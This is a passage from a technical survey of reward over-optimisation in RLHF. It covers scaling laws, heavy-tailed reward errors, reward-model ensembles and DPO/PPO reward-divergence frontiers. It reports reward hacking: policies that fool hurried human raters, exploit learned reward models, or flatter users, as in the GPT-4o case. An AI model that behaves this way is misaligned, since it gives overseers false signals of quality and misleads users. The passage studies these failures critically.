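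Random labelling errors shrink a measured difference without reversing it. If a labeller picks the wrong summary 20% of the time, a policy that truly wins 70% of comparisons appears to win $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 62%. With 100 comparisons the standard error is about 5 points, so the lead would still be visible, and more comparisons would make it clearer.

Adding raters does not help if the same argument persuades all of them. Suppose each rater independently approves wrong answers at the rates from the task-specific setting. A majority of five raters would then approve 33% of wrong answers before training, compared with 41% for a single rater, and 77% after training, compared with 65%. High agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy either. In the programming task, one rater's judgements correlated with another's at 0.63 but with true correctness at only 0.49. The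 crude two-test reward correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, so it predicted them better than true correctness did.

Wen and colleagues balanced most of their sample between right and wrong outputs, so each false-positive rate is based on about 100 questions. The rates increased by 18 to 24 points, with a standard error of roughly 7 points for each increase. The small number of raters is a greater weakness for programming. Nine of the ten students made more errors after training, but a test across raters gave a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 for the two question-answering settings. The estimates are probably conservative because Wen and colleagues had already dismissed candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

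The time limit accounts for some of the errors. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and raters had three. They used all of it both before and after the model was trained, so they did not become lazier. The benchmark's correct answers came from three to five readers per question who had no time limit, so people could evidently answer these questions with enough time. The result therefore applies to hurried judgement, which makes up most preference data. Wen and colleagues note that users of public comparison sites may spend a minute on a vote.

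### Length, confidence and flattery

Stiennon and colleagues measured how summary length affected labellers' preferences. Their policies had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered labellers' preference for the larger policy by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model. The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. A length-controlled comparison would therefore be a sensible addition to any preference study, though it corrects for only one feature of style.

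Confidence and agreeableness are harder to control for. Lambert describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 after which the model praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy. The case agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding in that replies can please a reader without being true. It arose in a commercial product, without the truncated passages used in their study. But it is an anecdote with no ratings from before and after the update, and it does not establish how much the preference data contributed.

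Replacing human raters with model judges may not avoid these weaknesses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that both human annotators and AI judges often fail to notice when an experimenter has replaced their stated preference with the opposite one. This bears on how much to trust raters' stated reasons, although the experiments are not about style. Wen and colleagues rely partly on raters' written explanations to describe how the policies misled people, but a rater who would accept a choice they never made may not know what persuaded them. The false-positive rates are safer evidence because they depend only on the verdicts and the correct answers.

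## Reward models checked against a stronger reward model

Measuring how quality changes over a whole training run takes thousands of human comparisons, because each point on the curve needs hundreds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model to see where the two scores diverged.

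The policy is a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, fine-tuned on human demonstrations to follow instructions. The gold model supplied 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held out for testing. In each pair, the answer with the higher gold score is labelled as better, so the data contain none of the disagreement found among human raters. Gao and colleagues also shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero. A gold score below zero therefore means the text is worse than the policy's average before training.

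### Best-of-n sampling and its divergence

Besides PPO, the experiments use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights alone. The reference model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No estimate from samples is needed for the divergence, because a formula gives it:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, let $F$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes that output $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F]$. For the best of $n$ draws, the average of $\log F$ is $-1/n$.

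| Answers per prompt | 2 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.19 | 1.84 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. If the reference model writes nearly the same answer every time, choosing among the answers changes almost nothing, so the true divergence is close to zero for any $n$. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore call the formula an upper bound.

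### The fitted curves

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)}$, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how soon over-optimisation cancels it. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient on a KL penalty.)

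Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. A run that goes that far has lost all its improvement in gold score, although its proxy score may have risen throughout.

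Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-n curve using results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small divergences. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It rises roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line extrapolates badly.

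### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fits every proxy size, so the improvement must come from a smaller $\beta$. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and delays it to 20 nats.

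More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. Experimenters might therefore be able to find the peak on a small policy and stop training a larger one at the same KL, but a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence for such a rule.

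Collecting fresh labels during training can also move the peak. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, so the total exceeds that of a single round by $\beta d \log k$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

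### A KL penalty raised the proxy score and left the gold score alone

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the policy reached a higher proxy score at each level of divergence, but the gold score at the same divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, an effect similar to stopping the run early.

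A reward-divergence frontier drawn with the proxy can therefore be misleading. The penalised runs look more efficient on it because they get more proxy reward per nat of divergence, but in this experiment the extra reward came from exploitation.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows its drift from the reference model even without an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seems to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. In the film-review experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised runs only at the end of training, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the unpenalised run would have stayed coherent if stopped at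 the same divergence as the penalised run.

### Why KL cannot show where the gold score turns

The best-of-n formula for divergence depends only on $n$, not on the reward. Picking the best of 100 answers by quality puts the policy 3.6 nats from the reference model, and so does picking the answer that comes first alphabetically. Divergence therefore measures how strongly the outputs were selected but not the criterion used to select them.

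KL divergence is also not a comparable measure of optimisation across training methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot and add little divergence. The two methods look more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO starts with a larger gap between the scores and peaks at a higher gold score.

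*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) concludes that the usual training dashboard, with one curve for reward and one for KL, does not show the decline. This follows from the experiment, even though the paper wrongly describes the gold scores as human preferences. The paper also claims that developers often omit a separate gold evaluation or run it only at the end, but it gives no numbers to support this.

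Gao and colleagues note that their gold-model method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation. If the gold model overrates some kind of text, a policy that learns to write it will appear to have improved. The problem probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the gold score falls. Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error, and suppose the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. Then the expected quality at a proxy score $u$ is

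$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but quality never goes down.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct such a policy, they raise the total probability of outputs that score above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. The table shows the results for $c = 1$ and two invented tails.

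| Probability of a reward above $t$ | Threshold $t$ | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 100 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The gain takes fewer nats as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme when the tail is heavy, but takes about one nat throughout when the tail is light.

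Such a policy writes almost exactly what the reference model writes, but on rare occasions produces an output with an extremely high reward. If true quality is light-tailed, it cannot improve when the divergence from the reference model is near zero. "Catastrophic" thus means that training greatly increases the reward without improving quality, though most of the text would still read normally.

The outcome is better for light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. This may be because the optimal policy from the first section multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(U/\beta)$, which equals $\exp(V/\beta)\exp(X/\beta)$. Since $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy selects for quality as strongly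 as it would if the proxy had no error.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using random token strings and ordinary chatbot answers. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average answer, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, too many to search, so worse ones may exist. Bounded rewards, such as a classifier score between 0 and 1, are safe from this failure.

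Yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error depends on quality, whereas the theorem for light tails requires the two to be independent. (The theorem for heavy tails doesn't require independence.) In their example, the proxy scores good and bad outputs exactly but mediocre outputs with a lot of noise. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to mediocre outputs, so selecting for high scores selects mediocre outputs. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, although the open ones did not.

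### Chi-squared divergence as the constraint

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right]$$

The proposal addresses the same weakness, though it wasn't a response to Kwa and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the paper containing it. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 lowers KL from 0.08 to 0.002 nats but increases the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000.

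Their argument starts from the observation that people choose a proxy because it tracks quality on ordinary text. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's outputs, and let $\Delta\tilde{R}$ and $\Delta R$ be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward. Dividing each gain by the reward's standard deviation $\sigma$ on those outputs gives

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde{R}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi, \pi_0)}\right)$$

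The square root is the largest amount of the proxy gain that could be error at that divergence. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1, true reward must have improved by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With the same proxy gain and a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. An experimenter also has to know $r$, which requires some measure of true quality on the reference model's text.

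The language-model experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The figures are medians over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Constraint | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No constraint | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The median for chi-squared is 0.13 higher than for KL, but that is only about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so its steadiness across seeds is a better argument for it. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best coefficient for each penalty, judged by the true reward, and a developer without that reward could not have picked it. They also found that enough optimisation could exploit their "true" reward model, so it is a rather weak standard.

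### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If each reward model has its own errors, a combination of several should be harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If four proxies give an answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6, the mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the variance rule with a weight of 0.5 gives 0.

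In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. The mean did over-optimise on the noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

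Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models with five different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, and their rankings diverged further as the policy trained against one of them.

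Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, especially when their members differed in pretraining. On Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by best-of-n sampling with the largest single reward models beat the reference model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

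Reward model ensembles couldn't fix errors that all their members made. If every member overrates lists by the same amount, the lowest score is as inflated as the mean, and the variance is zero. The share of chatbot answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

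Coste and colleagues could hardly have detected this kind of failure, because their proxy reward models were trained on a gold model's judgments. If the gold model scored lists too highly, those scores would still count as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors by examining the text and measuring features such as length.

The same problem affects held-out rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, to compare the outputs. The PaLM 2 comparisons revealed more exploitation under PPO, with win rates that fell as KL grew. Eisenstein and colleagues also argue that the gap between the two reward models in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, described in the first section, probably understated the exploitation, because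 both started from models with the same pretraining data.

### An arithmetic puzzle with an exact answer

When a program can check the answer, it can compute the true reward without a gold model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a small GPT-2 model to combine three or four numbers arithmetically to reach a target number. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, it might write "4+6=10,10-2=8,8*3=24". A correct solution gets a true reward of 1, correct arithmetic that misses the target gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. After supervised training, the model solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the kinds it had trained on.

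A reward model trained on the model's attempts at the puzzles was nearly as good as the true reward at picking the best of five answers. Its picks were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the true reward. It did much worse on unfamiliar combinations of puzzle length and target, where its picks from 20 answers were correct 12.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the true reward.

PPO against this learned reward model, with no KL penalty or other restriction, drove accuracy to zero. PPO against the true reward, also without a KL penalty, kept improving. The comparison points to the learned reward as the cause of the collapse, since PPO needed no constraint when trained on the true reward.

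In six samples that Zhang and colleagues print, the wrong answers score between 1.4 and 4.2 and the right ones score 6.0 and 8.9. The collapse is surprising because the reward model still scored right answers above wrong ones, but the policy may not have been able to produce right answers reliably. Suppose an attempt to solve the problem succeeds 40% of the time, a success scores 7 and a failure scores 1. The average is 3.4, so a type of wrong answer that reliably scores 3.5 gets more reward. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy settled on wrong answers with moderate to high scores, which fits this explanation, though they don't test it.

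They found no KL penalty that worked well. A strong one stopped the policy from learning, and a weak one let accuracy drop. They replaced it with a rule that gives a score of −40 to any answer containing a token outside the reference model's most probable 95%. The listed settings suggest that their main run used this rule. Accuracy in that run rose for 2,500 steps, then fell below its starting level.

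### How well reward models track quality in 2026

The puzzle illustrates why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results. A reward model also has to be reliable on the unusual outputs that optimisation tends to produce.

*HARVE* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit them. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Against an attack called hedge stripping, one of them did so in only 21.4% of pairs, so as a held-out reward it would have done worse than chance on that attack. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most categories than several smaller ones. The answers were altered deliberately, and a trained policy may find other exploits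 or none of these.

Full training runs give similar results. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), policies trained on mathematics problems against standard reward models lost accuracy to varying degrees as the predicted reward diverged from it. Accuracy was judged by whether the final answer was correct, so a faulty gold model can't explain the decline. The paper promotes its own reward model as the remedy, which gives its researchers a reason to choose baselines that fail, but the decline matches the one in the puzzle. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

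## Reward plotted against divergence in the DPO sentiment experiment

A plot of reward against divergence has one point for each policy, with its KL divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. The reward-divergence frontier is the upper edge of the region that policies can reach. It starts at the reference model's average reward at zero divergence and rises towards the reward of the best output, flattening as it rises. Tightening the divergence constraint moves the optimal policy left along this curve, and the slope is the rate at which reward falls as divergence decreases.

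### The slope as a price

The policies on the frontier are the optimal policies $\pi^*$ from the first section, one for each value of the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Let $R$ be the average reward of such a policy and $K$ its KL divergence, and write $t$ for $1/\beta$. The constant $Z$ is the reference model's average of $\exp(t\,r(x))$, and both quantities follow from it:

$$R = \frac{d}{dt}\log Z, \qquad K = tR - \log Z$$

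The first equation holds because differentiating $\log Z$ gives an average of the reward in which each output has the weight $\exp(t\,r(x))/Z$, and these weights turn the reference model into $\pi^*$. The second is the average of $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$, which equals $t\,r(x) - \log Z$ for each output. Differentiating $K$ gives $R + t\,\frac{dR}{dt} - R$, so only $t\,\frac{dR}{dt}$ remains, and

$$\frac{dR}{dK} = \frac{1}{t} = \beta$$

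$\beta$ is the reward that a developer gives up by tightening the constraint by one nat, though this is exact only for small changes. Because the curve flattens, tightening by a whole nat lowers the reward by more than $\beta$, and loosening by a whole nat raises it by less. $\beta$ also depends on the units of reward, so a value of 0.1 means something different in an experiment with a different reward.

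Take a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time. The cheapest way to raise the success rate to $p$ is to make every successful output more likely by the same factor. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the divergence and the price are

$$K = p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}$$

| Success rate | KL (nats) | Price (reward per nat) |
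|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | unbounded |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.228 |
| 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0 |

The first 0.1 of reward requires 0.04 nats of divergence, while the last 0.1 requires 0.54. If a developer tightens the divergence constraint from 1.76 nats to 0.76, the success rate drops from 0.9 to about 0.60. This drop of about 0.30 is larger than the 0.228 estimated from the slope.

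### How the sentiment experiment worked

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and used such a plot to compare it with PPO. The policy is GPT-2 Large, and its task is to continue an IMDB film review in a positive tone from the first two to eight tokens. The reference model, trained with supervision on IMDB reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier scored them. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total, with the higher-scoring continuation in each pair marked as preferred.

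DPO trained directly on these pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Another version of PPO used the classifier's scores instead of a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues ran this version with both an off-the-shelf implementation and their own, which normalised the rewards and had better-tuned hyperparameters.

The experiment varied the strength of the KL constraint, using KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 training steps, it measured the average classifier score and the KL divergence per sequence on test openings, so each run contributed several points to the plot. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores and DPO trained only on pairwise preferences derived from them.

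The plot also included unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred continuations and lowers that of rejected ones, without a reference model. On a harder task, summarising Reddit posts, this method produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times, and Rafailov and colleagues left it out of that comparison. DPO changes the two probabilities in the same directions, but it multiplies each update by

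$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred text, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Once the preferred text leads by 4 on this scale, the factor is 0.018 and the pair has almost no further influence. Without such a brake, training can push the rejected text's log-probability down indefinitely.

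### Why DPO's lead does not change the price

The frontier depends only on the reward and the reference model, so the constraint reduces the achievable reward by the same amount whichever method a developer uses. In theory, DPO and PPO also have the same objective and optimum. PPO with the classifier's scores was trained on exactly the reward that the plot shows, so perfect optimisation would have put it on the frontier, with no method above it. DPO's points were above PPO's, so PPO fell short of its own optimum. The gap is therefore not evidence that the constraint reduces reward less under DPO.

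The horizontal distance between a run and the frontier measures this shortfall exactly. If $\pi$ is any policy and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy with the same average reward, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

This holds because $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ depends on an output only through its reward, so its average is the same for both policies. The last term is the divergence that didn't increase the reward. In the binary example, a success rate of 0.5 requires only 0.51 nats of divergence. If a run reaches that rate at 1.76 nats, the other 1.25 nats come from changes that don't affect the reward, such as using certain names or phrases more often.

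Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties partly to noisy updates. To reduce the noise, PPO has to estimate the expected reward for each prompt, usually with a second network. DPO doesn't need this estimate because it compares two texts for the same prompt, so the expected reward cancels.

DPO may also have been well below the frontier. Suppose the classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1 and the reference model writes a positive continuation only one time in ten. A model could then always write positive continuations with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, and even the lowest KL target for PPO was 3. If half of the reference model's continuations were positive, 0.69 nats would be enough. The plot therefore shows how the methods rank, but not how much unnecessary divergence the best one had.

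DPO's $\beta$ values don't give the reward penalty per nat of divergence. The preference labels contain no noise, since the continuation with the higher score is always labeled as preferred, however small the difference. The DPO loss can therefore keep falling as the policy widens the gap between preferred and rejected texts, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the divergence a run reaches depends partly on when training stops. The labels also don't record the size of the difference between two scores, so DPO's $\beta$ is not in classifier points per nat.

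### A sentiment classifier as the true reward

Rafailov and colleagues call the classifier the ground truth, although the policies in the film-review experiment scored highly on a similar classifier by writing stock praise. The frontier does not measure fluency or diversity. The researchers did pay some attention to the text, switching to a larger model and a larger classifier after finding that the default model generated low-quality text and the default classifier gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

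A low KL divergence again does little to prevent stock praise, which would be harder to notice here than in the earlier experiment because the openings are short. Almost any praise is a coherent continuation of "This film", so a diversity score pooled over many continuations would be a better check than a coherence rating.

### Online DPO against P3O

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, found DPO less efficient than their method, P3O. In P3O, the policy generates two answers to each prompt and is updated on the difference between their rewards. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. This can change PPO's updates, but the zero point cancels in the difference that P3O uses. The version of DPO they tested differs from the original because the policy generates new pairs during training and a reward model labels them.

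On Reddit summaries, this online DPO had a KL divergence 25% higher than P3O's at equal reward. The figures for chatbot answers are similar.

| Policy | Reward | KL (nats) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference model | −1.195 | 0 | 112.7 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109.0 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80.5 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 88.8 |

DPO and P3O earned almost the same reward, but DPO's KL divergence was 22% higher. In direct comparisons, DPO's answer had the higher reward 49.5% of the time, but GPT-4, the judge, preferred it only 45.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that win rates by reward must be adjusted for KL to match GPT-4's judgements. This makes sense if a policy that diverges more gets more of its reward from errors in the reward model, as the gold-score curves in the previous section would suggest. However, the effect is small and comes from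 a single pair of policies. With 280 comparisons, for example, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 3 percentage points.

Dividing each policy's gain in reward by its KL gives 0.091 per nat for P3O, 0.083 for PPO and 0.075 for DPO. These ratios are a poor way to rank methods because they favour policies with a small KL. In the binary example, the optimal policy with a success rate of 0.5 gains 0.78 per nat and the one with 0.9 gains 0.46, although both are on the frontier. A fair comparison holds either reward or KL fixed.

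Both papers found that the method they introduced had the best frontier. Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for P3O and DPO too, which was fair to PPO but may have put DPO at a disadvantage. They also varied the KL coefficient for P3O from 0.02 to 0.2, and found that larger values slightly improved the reward at a given divergence but lowered the final reward by a larger amount. In theory the coefficient only selects a point on the frontier, so a shift in the whole curve is another sign of imperfect optimisation. The improvement may not be useful, since Gao and colleagues saw the same effect in their proxy scores but no benefit in their gold scores.

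### Estimating the ideal frontier without training

To tell how much divergence a method wastes, one needs the frontier itself. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimate it from the reference model's outputs alone. This is possible because the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. For each prompt, the reference model writes $n$ answers, a reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and each answer gets the weight $w_i = \exp(r_i/\beta)$. The optimal policy's reward and divergence are then approximately

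$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \hat{K} = \frac{\hat{R}}{\beta} - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\right)$$

The gain over the reference model is $\hat{R}$ minus the unweighted average of the scores. The paper writes this gain as a covariance, which has the same value. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ and averaging over prompts gives the whole curve.

The binary example can be checked by hand. If one of ten answers succeeds and $\beta$ is 0.455, the successful answer has a weight of 9 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The estimated success rate is then 9/18, or 0.5, and the estimated divergence is $0.5/0.455 - \log 1.8$, or 0.51 nats, as in the table.

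Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an exact formula for the optimal gain:

$$\Delta R = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0, \pi^*)\big]$$

At a success rate of 0.5, the gain is $0.455 \times (0.51 + 0.37)$, or 0.40. This is larger than $\beta$ times the KL because the first nats added more reward than the last one. Earlier work gave only an upper limit, proportional to the square root of the KL, for rewards without heavy tails.

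The researchers used 10,000 answers per prompt and values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. About 1,000 answers gave nearly the same curve over most of the range, while 10 or 100 gave curves that were too low and ended too early. They ended early because $\hat{K}$ cannot exceed $\log n$ for $n$ answers, a maximum it reaches when $\beta$ is so small that all the weight falls on the best answer. This maximum is 2.3 nats for 10 answers, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. The published curve for one task ends at 9.14 nats, so its far end must depend on very few answers per prompt, and the true frontier may be higher there.

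In that task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to give safe responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. The comparison included best-of-n sampling, PPO, and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Largest gain in reward | Share of estimated limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 2.722 | 98 |
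| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75 |

Each gain is the largest that the method reached anywhere between 0 and 9.14 nats, so the shares don't compare policies at equal divergence. But PPO and GRPO were also well below the limit at every divergence tested, both here and on Reddit summaries. Best-of-n sampling stayed close to the limit throughout. At the highest divergences, some of this agreement is expected, because the limit is estimated with a weighted average dominated by the best of 10,000 answers, which is nearly what best-of-n measures there. The agreement at a few nats is therefore better evidence that best-of-n comes close to the limit.

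Two of the PPO runs differed only in their learning rate, according to the listed settings. Both used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so the constraint had the same weight in each. One run gained 0.918 and the other 1.908, and this difference came from how well PPO optimised.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test DPO, because it has no explicit reward model. The sentiment experiment would be a good place to test it, since its reference model and classifier are both small. About 1,000 continuations per opening should be enough to show how close DPO came to the limit.

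### What to put on the vertical axis

The same method can predict over-optimisation if one computes the weights from the proxy reward and uses them to average a different reward. Suppose 10 of 100 reference answers are good and score 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. One flawed answer scores 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the other 89 score 0 on both.

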